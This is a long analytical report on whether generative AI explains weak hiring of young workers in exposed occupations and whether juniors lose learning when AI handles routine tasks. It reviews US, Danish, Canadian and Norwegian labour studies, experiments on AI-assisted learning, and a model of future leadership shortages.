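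The Stanford economists replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They used data from a 2020 study by Gregor Zens and colleagues, which the Google economists had cited in support of their own view. That study found that changes in interest rates hit workers harder if their tasks were easily automated. But when the Stanford economists compared its estimates with AI exposure, they found that the occupations most exposed to AI were less sensitive to interest rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The two sides may disagree because "easily automated" in 2020 mostly meant routine work, while language models can also write and analyse.

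Brynjolfsson and colleagues split occupations into two halves by how sensitive they are to interest rates. In both halves, young people's employment declined more in the jobs most exposed to AI than in the average job. This weakens the interest-rate explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the data on rate sensitivity use broad occupational groups and do not separate young workers from older ones.

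If downturns always hit young people in AI-exposed jobs first, earlier recessions should show the same pattern. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* tests this by applying today's exposure scores to US industries in earlier periods. It compares workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16% relative to these comparisons in the recent period. It also fell by about 15% in and after the 2001 recession and by about 18% in and after the 2008–09 recession, and AI cannot have caused those earlier declines.

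An ordinary hiring slump can produce a gap of this size, but in both earlier episodes exposed industries lost older workers as well as young ones. Since 2022 they have lost about 13% of their young workers, while their older workforce seems to have grown slightly. The recent gap is also larger than is typical outside downturns.

### Over-hiring, software taxes and work moved elsewhere

If companies are correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic, hiring should fall most where the boom was largest, and the falls should stop once staffing is back to normal. Canadian jobs that involve a lot of coding fit the first prediction. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that their hiring rate rose above 5% around 2020 and 2021, had fallen to 2.5% in the six months before November 2022, and was 1.9% in the six months before August 2026. Most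 of the fall therefore came before ChatGPT. Learning News' *Was 2025 really the worst year to graduate?* reports that the data company Revelio Labs found a similar gradual weakening for US graduates, which began as the post-pandemic hiring surge faded. It is less clear why companies that hired too many people of all ages in 2021 would still be avoiding 23-year-olds in 2026 while employing more people in their forties.

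A change in US tax law also made software developers more expensive. Until 2022, companies could deduct the cost of developing software, including salaries, from the same year's profits. From then on, they had to spread the deduction over five years, or 15 for work done abroad. A start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' salaries would have made no profit, but could deduct only $100,000 in the first year. It would have owed $189,000 in federal tax, which is 21% of the other $900,000. In 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the US.

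The tax rule should have reduced the employment of American developers of all ages, especially at companies short of cash, with some recovery after 2025. It may well have contributed to the early decline in software. But it doesn't explain why young accountants and customer service staff fell behind, and the Stanford result hardly changes when computer occupations are excluded. A US tax rule also can't explain why young programmers in France have had similar trouble.

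The effect of offshoring is harder to distinguish from that of AI. People do most AI-exposed work at a computer, which also makes it easy to move to a cheaper country. If offshoring is the cause, the missing junior jobs should turn up at the same companies' foreign offices or suppliers, which payroll records from one country don't cover. Comparing occupations within a firm doesn't separate the two explanations, because a company can move its junior accounting jobs abroad and keep its warehouse jobs at home.

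Working from home raises the same problem. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, describes research which found that remote work weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. A plausible reason is that beginners are harder to train at a distance. If so, young people in the same occupations should do worse at companies that stayed remote than at companies that brought staff back to the office.

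Universities may also be producing more graduates than employers need. *No Country for Young Grads* (Levanon, Sigelman and colleagues, 2025) lists this "graduate glut" among several causes, along with leaner staffing and the loss of junior tasks to AI. A glut would help explain why the Stanford gap halves after adjustment for education. But *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* cites a comparison in which young people without degrees were also struggling, which a glut would not explain.

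### Whether the decline began too early

According to Iscenko and Curto Millet, almost half of the decline the Stanford economists found for young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only let companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software since March, and it did not launch a version with privacy assurances for businesses until August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US companies planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the following six months. It seems unlikely that employers across the country had already reorganised their junior jobs around a chatbot that often made things up.

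*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also dates the start of the deterioration to before November 2022. Even a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research calls the timing of the decline "somewhat surprising", because AI models could do so little in 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept much of this argument. When they control for shocks to individual firms, the relative decline for young people in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They write that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. But the within-firm gap was still growing in October 2025.

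The concession makes their case more plausible, since a decline that begins in 2024 fits the spread of AI much better than one that begins the month ChatGPT appeared. But it also means that it is wrong to use charts that start in November 2022 to attribute the whole fall to AI. And the evidence for the later start depends on the within-firm estimates, which the Stanford economists have since found to be sensitive to how they are calculated.

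Employers could also have cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested this to explain the early drop in their data. It would be an effect of AI, or at least of beliefs about it, but any test based on when companies adopted the technology would miss it.

### Danish employers that adopted chatbots

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) comes closer than most studies to a direct test, because the researchers asked workers in Denmark whether their employers had adopted AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, legal professionals and office clerks. They linked the answers to government records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, and compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not,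 before and after the release of ChatGPT.

Early-career employment had declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark too. Overall, young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from a base of about 8%. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a point. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. If all of them had experienced the largest decline the data allow, AI would have reduced the overall share by

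0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points.

That is a little under a quarter of the 0.6-point fall, and it is an upper limit. The most likely value is about zero.

This result is hard to reconcile with the Harvard study. A third of a point is about 4% of an 8% share, so a decline like the 9% that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at American firms that adopted AI would probably have shown up in the Danish data. Encouraging chatbot use is a smaller step than recruiting someone to install AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect even where employers also provided their own chatbot and training.

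The comparison has weaknesses, most of which would hide an effect. At workplaces with no chatbot initiative, about 40% of workers had used a chatbot anyway, and 7% used one daily. Even at workplaces with the most extensive initiatives, only 28% used one daily. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that if employers cut hiring in anticipation of AI, adopters and non-adopters may have cut it by similar amounts. The records also end in December 2024, so they cover at most a year of the period in which the Stanford economists find a clear effect within firms, and little of the time since companies began to use AI agents.

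The work had changed more than the number of workers, which suggests that entry-level work can change a good deal before the number of entry-level jobs does. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces with chatbot initiatives, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI produced.

In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe and more than twice the EU average of 15%. Researchers there used three methods and found no evidence that young workers are particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News (2026). They saw a slight tendency in the same direction as in the US and Sweden, but it was too small to distinguish from chance. This makes a large effect less likely but doesn't rule out a small one.

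### Canada's weak youth hiring

Statistics Canada's study, published in late October 2026, uses labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. It found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures since November 2022, including among younger workers. Between the six months before November 2022 and the six months before August 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, a drop of about 18%. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell from 3.2% to 3%, a drop of about 6%. If AI were the main cause, one would expect hiring to have fallen more in the jobs where it could more easily replace people.

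Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, told CityNews that US tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth were affecting the labour market at the same time. Economists at the bank TD also favour a general slowdown as the explanation. They found that employment and output growth were falling together in Canadian industries, whether or not these were exposed to AI. In the US, by contrast, the Burning Glass Institute reported that some office sectors lost jobs while their output grew, which a general slowdown explains less well.

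The Canadian figures are strong evidence that AI is not the main reason young Canadians in general struggle to find work, but weaker evidence about the office jobs from which companies choose their managers. Many people aged 15 to 29 work in shops and restaurants, and *The Weakest Link*, a study of Canada's youth labour market, found that vacancies for entry-level posts such as cashiers and shelf stockers had fallen more sharply than others. If shop hiring falls sharply for reasons unrelated to AI, a comparison between shops and offices will not show a smaller AI effect in offices.

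The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people from occupations highly exposed to AI have become less likely to find work relative to those from less exposed occupations. The rates at which people in the two groups leave or lose their jobs have remained about equal, so the problem is in hiring, as it is in the American payroll data. However, the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT was released.

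### The Yale Budget Lab's series on occupations

The Yale Budget Lab regularly measures how quickly the mix of occupations in the US is changing. Its October 2025 paper, *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was in wide use. It also found no relation between occupations' exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. An early 2026 update, described by Fortune, found that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before. *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by June the researchers still saw no major unemployment from AI and compared its impact to that of the early internet.

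This is good evidence against mass displacement, which the Stanford economists don't claim is happening. It is less informative about junior hiring. If an accounting firm hires an experienced accountant instead of a graduate, the number of accountants and the mix of occupations are the same either way. Young people in exposed occupations are also a small group. If they made up 2% of the workforce and their number fell by 15%, total employment would fall by 0.3%, which ordinary monthly changes could easily hide.

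### AI as an excuse

Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI washing". Citing AI can make cuts look planned, whereas admitting to falling sales or careless hiring in 2021 reflects badly on management. Amazon, which cut more than 30,000 roles between October 2025 and early 2026, is a common example, but accounts of its reasons differ. The Globe and Mail wrote that the company blamed AI, while Fortune reported that it cited a wish to reduce bureaucracy. Companies may also keep quiet about AI if they fear a public backlash, so their explanations are unreliable and could either overstate or understate its role.

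The Globe and Mail also cites a study in which fewer than 5% of US layoffs in 2025 resulted from adopting AI. This suggests that AI is a minor cause of layoffs, but layoff figures do not include cuts in graduate hiring, which companies rarely announce. The charge of AI washing matters more for employer surveys, because HR heads who told Gartner that a business leader had stopped entry-level hiring because of AI may have been repeating the reason that leader gave. The charge does not apply to the payroll and résumé studies, which do not use employers' explanations.

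### Why national results differ

Much of the disagreement between countries comes from researchers measuring different things.

| Country | Young workers | What researchers compared | Data end | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Stanford) | Aged 22–25 | More and less exposed occupations | June 2026 | 19% relative gap in employment |
| Denmark | Early-career, in 11 occupations | Workplaces that do and do not encourage chatbots | December 2024 | No difference in young workers' share |
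| Canada | Aged 15–29 | Occupations AI could more easily replace and those with low exposure | August 2026 | Hiring rate fell more in low-exposure jobs |

A wide age group can dilute an effect. If employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in an occupation falls by 15%, and they are a third of its workers aged 15 to 29, the wider group shrinks by only 5%. The way a study scores exposure to AI can also affect the results. Statistics Canada, unlike the Stanford economists, considers whether AI would replace workers or assist them, so a lawyer's job might count as highly exposed on the Stanford scale and as mostly helped by AI on the Canadian one.

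Countries also differ in how much they use AI. About 19% of Canadian businesses use it, up from 12% a year earlier and 6% the year before that (Wyonch, 2026), so a small effect in Canada would not be surprising. Countries are hard to rank by AI use, though, because the Canadian figure counts businesses, the Norwegian one counts workers and the Danish one counts workplaces that encourage chatbots.

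Employment law influences which workers a slowdown hurts most. Where dismissing permanent staff is expensive, as in France, employers are more likely to stop hiring. Swedish law favours long-serving staff, so job cuts may fall on young workers whatever their cause. But Danish employers, much like American ones, can hire and fire at low cost, so the law probably does not explain why the Danish and Harvard studies found different results at companies that adopt AI.

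### Records that could identify the cause

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know, for a large number of employers, when each began using AI, for which tasks and how heavily. They would have to link this to the age and experience of everyone the employer hired, and to whether it replaced the juniors who left. Records of sales, borrowing and hiring abroad would help to test the rival causes:

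- If AI is doing juniors' work, junior hiring should fall after adoption, in the tasks AI has taken over, while output holds up.
- If interest rates are responsible, it should fall equally at adopters and non-adopters with similar debts, and recover when borrowing gets cheaper.
- If companies are correcting for over-hiring, the largest cuts should be at those that hired most in 2021.
- If the work has moved abroad, juniors should appear on a foreign payroll.
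- If employers are acting on expectations, hiring should fall before adoption, and most where executives expected most from AI.

To test the last of these, researchers would have to ask executives about their expectations in advance, because few will remember them accurately two years later. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* also calls for measuring AI use before the hiring decision. Otherwise, a company that turned to AI because it could not find recruits would look like one that stopped recruiting because of AI.

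Denmark already has most of the necessary system, and a new survey round linked to records through 2026 would cover the years when AI agents spread. In the US, payroll companies record whom employers hire, and AI companies have data on how much their business customers use their products, but they would have to combine the two datasets without exposing either. Even then, employers choose when to adopt AI, and growing companies may choose differently from struggling ones, which could distort the comparison. A large company willing to make some offices wait could avoid that problem by introducing AI agents first in randomly chosen offices and comparing how many juniors each office hires over the next two years.

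## Whether junior staff still learn when AI does the routine work

Counts of junior hires don't measure how much those juniors learn. Talogy's respondents fear a loss of leadership skills because they assume that routine tasks build judgement, as do many other HR leaders. Human Resources Director's *Entry-level roles and AI* (2026) quotes Sarah Novelli, head of people and culture at the facilities management company BGIS, who looked up employment questions in the legislation when she was a beginner. She can now tell when ChatGPT gets such a question wrong, but said today's juniors "don't have that yet".

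Novelli's account is plausible, but people can't easily tell which part of their career taught them a particular skill. Novelli may have learned to spot wrong answers by looking up the rules, or from the years of disputes and awkward conversations that followed. If Novelli learned it mostly in those later years, juniors could skip much of the looking up and lose little.

### How routine tasks could build judgement

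Learning by doing means gaining skill and judgement by performing real tasks, usually under supervision and starting with simple ones, such as a monthly sales report for a junior analyst. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well someone does during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do later without help. Fan (2026) reviews experiments on AI and learning in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* and points out that practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning. People learn partly by recalling rules and by noticing and fixing mistakes, so a tool that does these things for a junior analyst can improve the current report without making the analyst better at writing the next one.

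A crude formula for the change in somebody's skill over a year is

N × g − f,

where N is the number of practice tasks, g is the average amount the person learns from each, and f is the skill they lose through disuse. AI could do harm through any of these terms. Juniors may get fewer practice tasks, juniors who use AI may learn less from each task, and experienced people may lose skills they already had. People who worry about AI and skills often treat these claims as one, but any of them could be true without the others.

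Doing more tasks can also make up for learning less from each. If AI lets a junior complete twice as many tasks and the junior learns 60% as much from each, the junior learns 20% more in the year. The amount learned also varies around the average. A junior probably learns more from the first monthly report than from the fortieth, so automating the fortieth may reduce the junior's learning very little.

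### Surgical trainees who lost practice to robots

Some employers in Strada's survey reported that juniors were getting fewer practice tasks. The best study of what happens to trainees in that position is about surgical robots rather than AI. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), the management researcher Matt Beane spent two years observing robotic and traditional surgery at five US hospitals and interviewed people at 13 more.

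In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs help, so a trainee, known as a resident, takes part and does more of the operation over the years. With a surgical robot, the surgeon can control the instruments from a console and needs much less help, so the resident mostly watches. UC Santa Barbara, Beane's university, quotes his estimate that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice". At that rate, a resident who would have operated for four hours in open surgery would operate for 12 to 24 minutes.

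Beane wrote on the medical website KevinMD (2018) that only a minority of residents found other effective ways to learn. These residents specialised in robotic technique early, rehearsed outside the operating theatre, and took on work near the limit of their ability with little supervision, a method hospitals are unlikely to adopt as training policy.

The robots removed the surgeons' need for residents' help, as AI does for a senior lawyer who no longer asks a junior to draft contracts, but both surgeons and residents kept their jobs. Beane's study is therefore good evidence that training can fail even when the number of trainees doesn't fall. It doesn't measure how much the residents' skills suffered, because fieldwork of this kind shows only how people lose practice and cope with the loss. Lost practice may also be easier to replace in offices. Unlike a resident, who can't repeat last month's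 operation, a junior analyst can compile last month's sales report again as an exercise, at no risk to anybody.

### Developers learning with and without an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers that tested whether people learn less from a task when AI helps with it. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so the company had no obvious interest in a result unfavourable to AI. The programmers knew the language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request, and both groups could search the web. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

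The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, but they mean percentage points; the AI group's score was about a quarter lower. They also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical member of the AI group would have done worse than about 77% of the people who worked without AI.

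The AI group was not significantly faster either, so they did not make up for learning less per task by completing more tasks. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Programmers seem to have learned much of what they did from their mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median AI user. Some errors came from misunderstanding the Trio library, and people had to work out how it behaves to fix them. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need if their job is to check what AI has written.

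### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| What the person did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
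| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. So on these figures, only half the AI users scored much lower than the programmers without it. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

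But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the groups were tiny. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. If so, telling the others to ask more questions would not double their scores.

The participants were also not juniors. More than half had been programming for at least seven years, and only four had less than four years' experience. They were beginners only at Trio, had no reason to expect to use it again, and were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as possible. A new employee who needs the library next week might pay more attention. But companies have since moved from chat assistants to AI agents that can do the whole task with little human involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning, which seems reasonable given how poorly the participants who delegated everything did.

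The quiz measured knowledge of Trio, but juniors may also need other skills. Somebody who delegates the code may learn how to specify a task or test the result, for example, and the experiment did not measure those skills.

### Answers, hints and explanations

Experiments with students suggest that the kind of AI help matters more than whether people get any. Fan describes a study in which Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam without help. When the same model gave hints instead of solutions, practice scores rose by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam results. Because students were assigned to the groups at random, ability and motivation can't explain the difference, though they might explain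 the differences in Shen and Tamkin's table.

Access to AI can also improve what people can do alone. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, those who had an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Liu and colleagues, however, found a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations across trials with 1,222 participants, mostly among those who had asked for solutions. In the longest follow-up, Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower.

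Making people do all the thinking doesn't solve the problem either. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those who received only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than those who received specific instructions. Beginners often don't know how to answer a question such as "how could you improve this?"

Fan concludes that the experiments do not show whether AI is eroding skills across the population. They are small, mostly involve students and follow people for a few months at most. Junior staff also have less reason than students to ask for hints, because they need to finish a piece of work rather than remember the method for an exam.

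### Customer service agents when the system was down

The strongest evidence that workers can learn from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer service agents at a business software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. (Brynjolfsson also led the Stanford payroll study.) The assistant read each online chat and suggested replies, which agents could use, edit or ignore. It was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents.

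Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled became no more productive and the quality of their chats declined slightly. New agents with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba. Customer ratings rose most for the agents who had started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who had started with the highest. The researchers left long-run learning to future work.

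Faster work by beginners does not prove they learned anything, because they may just have been copying good suggestions. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond could check this because the AI assistant sometimes broke down. One morning in September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed it, and nearly all chats went without suggestions. If agents had merely come to depend on the assistant, they should have fallen back to their old speed or below it during such outages.

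During outages of the AI assistant, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the beginning, not among those who had mostly ignored them. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* concludes that the system did not make the workforce less skilled and helped agents learn and retain answers.

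That summary is fair, but the evidence from outages is weaker than the headline results. Outages were rare and did not happen at random, and the estimates are so noisy that the time saved appears larger without the assistant than with it. The researchers could measure only how long chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem, and a chat can be short but still handled badly. Agents who followed the advice may already have been keener to learn.

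In the call centre, the people who followed AI most closely learned most, while in Shen and Tamkin's experiment the people who relied on it most learned least. But the work was very different. Call-centre agents saw within seconds how a customer reacted to a suggested reply, and they met similar problems repeatedly. The assistant made no suggestions in 30–40% of chats even when it was working, and agents adopted only about 38% of the suggestions it did make. They still did most of the job themselves, with good examples in front of them, whereas a programmer who pasted in a complete solution had nothing left to do.

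### Doctors working without AI after using it

Evidence about experienced people comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021, the centres used AI on some days to mark possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

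When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they started using AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less attentive when it is off.

The same doctors' results with AI make this explanation less certain. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is also below the earlier 28.4%, though the difference could be chance. If the doctors had only become dependent on AI, they would probably have done at least as well with it as they did before, so something else may have changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number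 of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who commented for Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have affected the results. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, differences small enough to be due to chance.

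The two results are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days and working without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. People may pay less attention while they are used to having help, then recover once they know it has gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation, and Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. If they are right, the Polish doctors had acquired a bad habit rather than lost a skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

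The results for the seven less experienced Norwegian doctors are more relevant to junior staff. AI raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. When they later worked without it, the rate was 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between patients, this was no better than at the start. So AI improved their performance but seems to have taught them little. Beginners who worked without AI throughout might have improved more over the same two years, or not at all, but the trial had no such group. Some of the seven also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

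*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported a more hopeful result. Trainees who had learned with AI later did better on their own. But the study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could make a large difference to the result.

### What managers and staff believe about lost skills

Surveys suggest that many people think AI is weakening their own or their colleagues' skills. General Assembly, which sells training, surveyed 510 HR and learning leaders at large companies in six countries, and 52% said AI use was degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration. *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports no test of communication skills, so the 52% figure reflects opinion. A head of training who sees more badly written emails could attribute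 them to AI, remote work or the latest recruits.

The HR software company Dayforce surveyed nearly 7,000 people, also in six countries. Tilo (2026), in *Is your organisation at risk of 'experience debt' from AI?*, reports that 65% said their people were losing the ability to do some tasks that AI does for them. Such a loss is easier to observe than a decline in collaboration, but also less alarming, since few employers mind that most accountants can no longer do long calculations by hand. Dayforce uses the term "experience debt" for the future harm from people losing chances to learn by doing, which a survey of present opinions can't measure.

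People can be right about their own learning. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI users correctly thought they had learned less. Some said they felt lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Surveys that ask people about their own behaviour are therefore more useful than those that ask leaders about everyone else. *Human Resources Director* reports that University of Melbourne researchers surveyed 32,352 workers in 47 countries, and two-thirds of those who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. That would include anyone who had done so even once, so the result doesn't show how many do it habitually.

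### From coding and colonoscopy to leadership

None of the experiments or field studies measured whether people became better at judging colleagues or taking responsibility for decisions. They are most relevant to the part of a manager's job that involves checking work. A head of software who can't find faults in code will struggle to supervise junior engineers or AI agents, and Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested something close to this fault-finding ability.

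The evidence from programming and colonoscopy is less relevant to judging people. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs, and a laboratory can confirm an adenoma. A manager who promotes the wrong person may need a year to notice, and can then attribute the poor results to the market. When feedback is that slow and ambiguous, people learn less from experience of any kind. Colonoscopy also depends largely on visual attention, and a lapse in attention is a poor guide to whether a manager would forget how to handle a resentful employee.

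Customer service is closer to leadership, because agents deal with upset people and have to work out what they want. When agents used the assistant, customers were politer and asked less often to speak to a manager. But the conversations were short and typed, mostly with strangers, and agents rarely had to live with the consequences. An experiment by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan also reviews, probably tested the skill nearest to leadership. In it, 968 people practised communicating with empathy while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. So AI can help people practise a skill that managers need, at least when the people do the talking, though the experiment doesn't show whether they were kinder to their colleagues a year later.

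Whether juniors learn to take responsibility is even harder to study. Mistakes made in experiments don't harm anyone, and the call-centre agents were responsible for their messages with or without AI. Optimists expect juniors to take responsibility earlier by approving what AI produces. That could work if juniors know enough to reject bad output, but approving work they can't check is a poor way to practise making decisions.

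Pessimists about the supply of future leaders also assume that skill at routine tasks later grows into judgement about people and strategy, but nobody has tested this. The studies examine whether people who skip a task become worse at that task. A junior analyst who compiles the sales report surely learns which figures to trust, and that will help in deciding what to do about a failing region. It is much less obvious that it will help in deciding whom to put in charge there, since plenty of excellent analysts become bad managers.

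### A study that would follow recruits for ten years

To settle the question, researchers would have to follow new recruits for long enough to see some of them lead. Fan proposes randomly varying whether AI gives people answers, hints or feedback, and linking records of their AI use, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do without it. Several large employers could run a trial like this with their graduate intakes. For the first year, they would randomly assign each team's juniors to one of three ways of working. In some teams, AI would do the routine tasks and juniors would check the results. In others, juniors would do the tasks themselves, and in the rest they would attempt the tasks before AI commented on their work. After that year, everyone would use AI in the same way.

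The researchers would test all the recruits without AI at the start, after one year and after three years. The tests would cover familiar tasks, unfamiliar tasks and reports with deliberate errors. Between the fifth and tenth years, the researchers would assess the recruits who had become managers. They could ask the managers' staff to rate them, count how many people leave their teams, and have outsiders who don't know how the managers were trained judge their decisions. They would also have to track recruits who moved to other companies, since the best may leave first.

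The study would need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's 0.74, that is 29, close to the 26 they had. An effect on leadership ten years later would surely be smaller. With d = 0.2, each group needs 392 people, and if the researchers lose touch with half of them, they must start with 784, or about 2,350 across the three groups. They would need still more because members of the same team tend to resemble each other, and perhaps several times as many if only a minority become managers.

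Keeping the groups apart would be difficult too. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, a quarter to a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and those sessions lasted only about an hour. Over a year, employers would have to control access through their own systems, and some juniors would still use their phones. The AI systems would also change several times before anyone was promoted, so the final results would apply to tools that companies no longer used. But the first tests would show within a year whether the juniors who had done the routine work themselves were better at finding the deliberate errors, in time for employers to change how they train the next intake.

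## Whether hiring fewer juniors now would leave too few leaders later

Graduates whom employers turned away in 2023 would have had ten years' experience in 2033, so it is too early to see whether anyone will miss them. The prediction that companies will run short of leaders depends on several assumptions:

- Employers will go on hiring fewer juniors for many years, and not just during a slump.
- The people they turn away will not gain similar experience elsewhere.
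- Employers cannot make up for the missing recruits by keeping more of their staff, promoting people sooner or recruiting from rivals.
- Employers that see the shortage coming will still do too little about it.
- Companies will need about as many experienced people in ten years as they do now.

The shortage gets smaller if any of these is wrong. Whether juniors learn less when AI does the routine work is a separate problem.

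### A hundred recruits after ten years

Suppose that an accounting firm hires 100 juniors every year, and that each year 15% of those who remain from an intake leave. After t years, an intake of H people has shrunk to

H × 0.85^t.

If a firm hires 100 juniors (H = 100), about 20 remain after ten years. If it hires only 60, about 12 remain. A firm that needs 20 people with ten years' experience is then eight short, but it has several ways to close the gap.

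| Way out | What the firm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit from rivals | Hires eight experienced people | 12 + 8 = 20 people |
| Keep more staff | Reduces annual losses from 15% to about 10% | 21 people after ten years |
| Promote sooner | Fills senior posts after seven years instead of ten | 19 people after seven years |
| Need fewer leaders | Reduces senior posts from 20 to 12 | 12 people for 12 posts |

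The firm would probably combine these. If annual losses fell to 13% and it promoted people after nine years, it would have about 17 candidates and need only three from outside.

Keeping more staff is the easiest of these options to underestimate, because a small improvement in retention adds up over ten years. Departures have already slowed along with hiring in both the American payroll records and the French contract data, partly because few other employers are hiring. Once experienced accountants become scarce, rivals will bid for them and departures will probably rise again. Promoting people after seven years works only if they are ready by then, and if AI slows their learning, they may need more than ten years.

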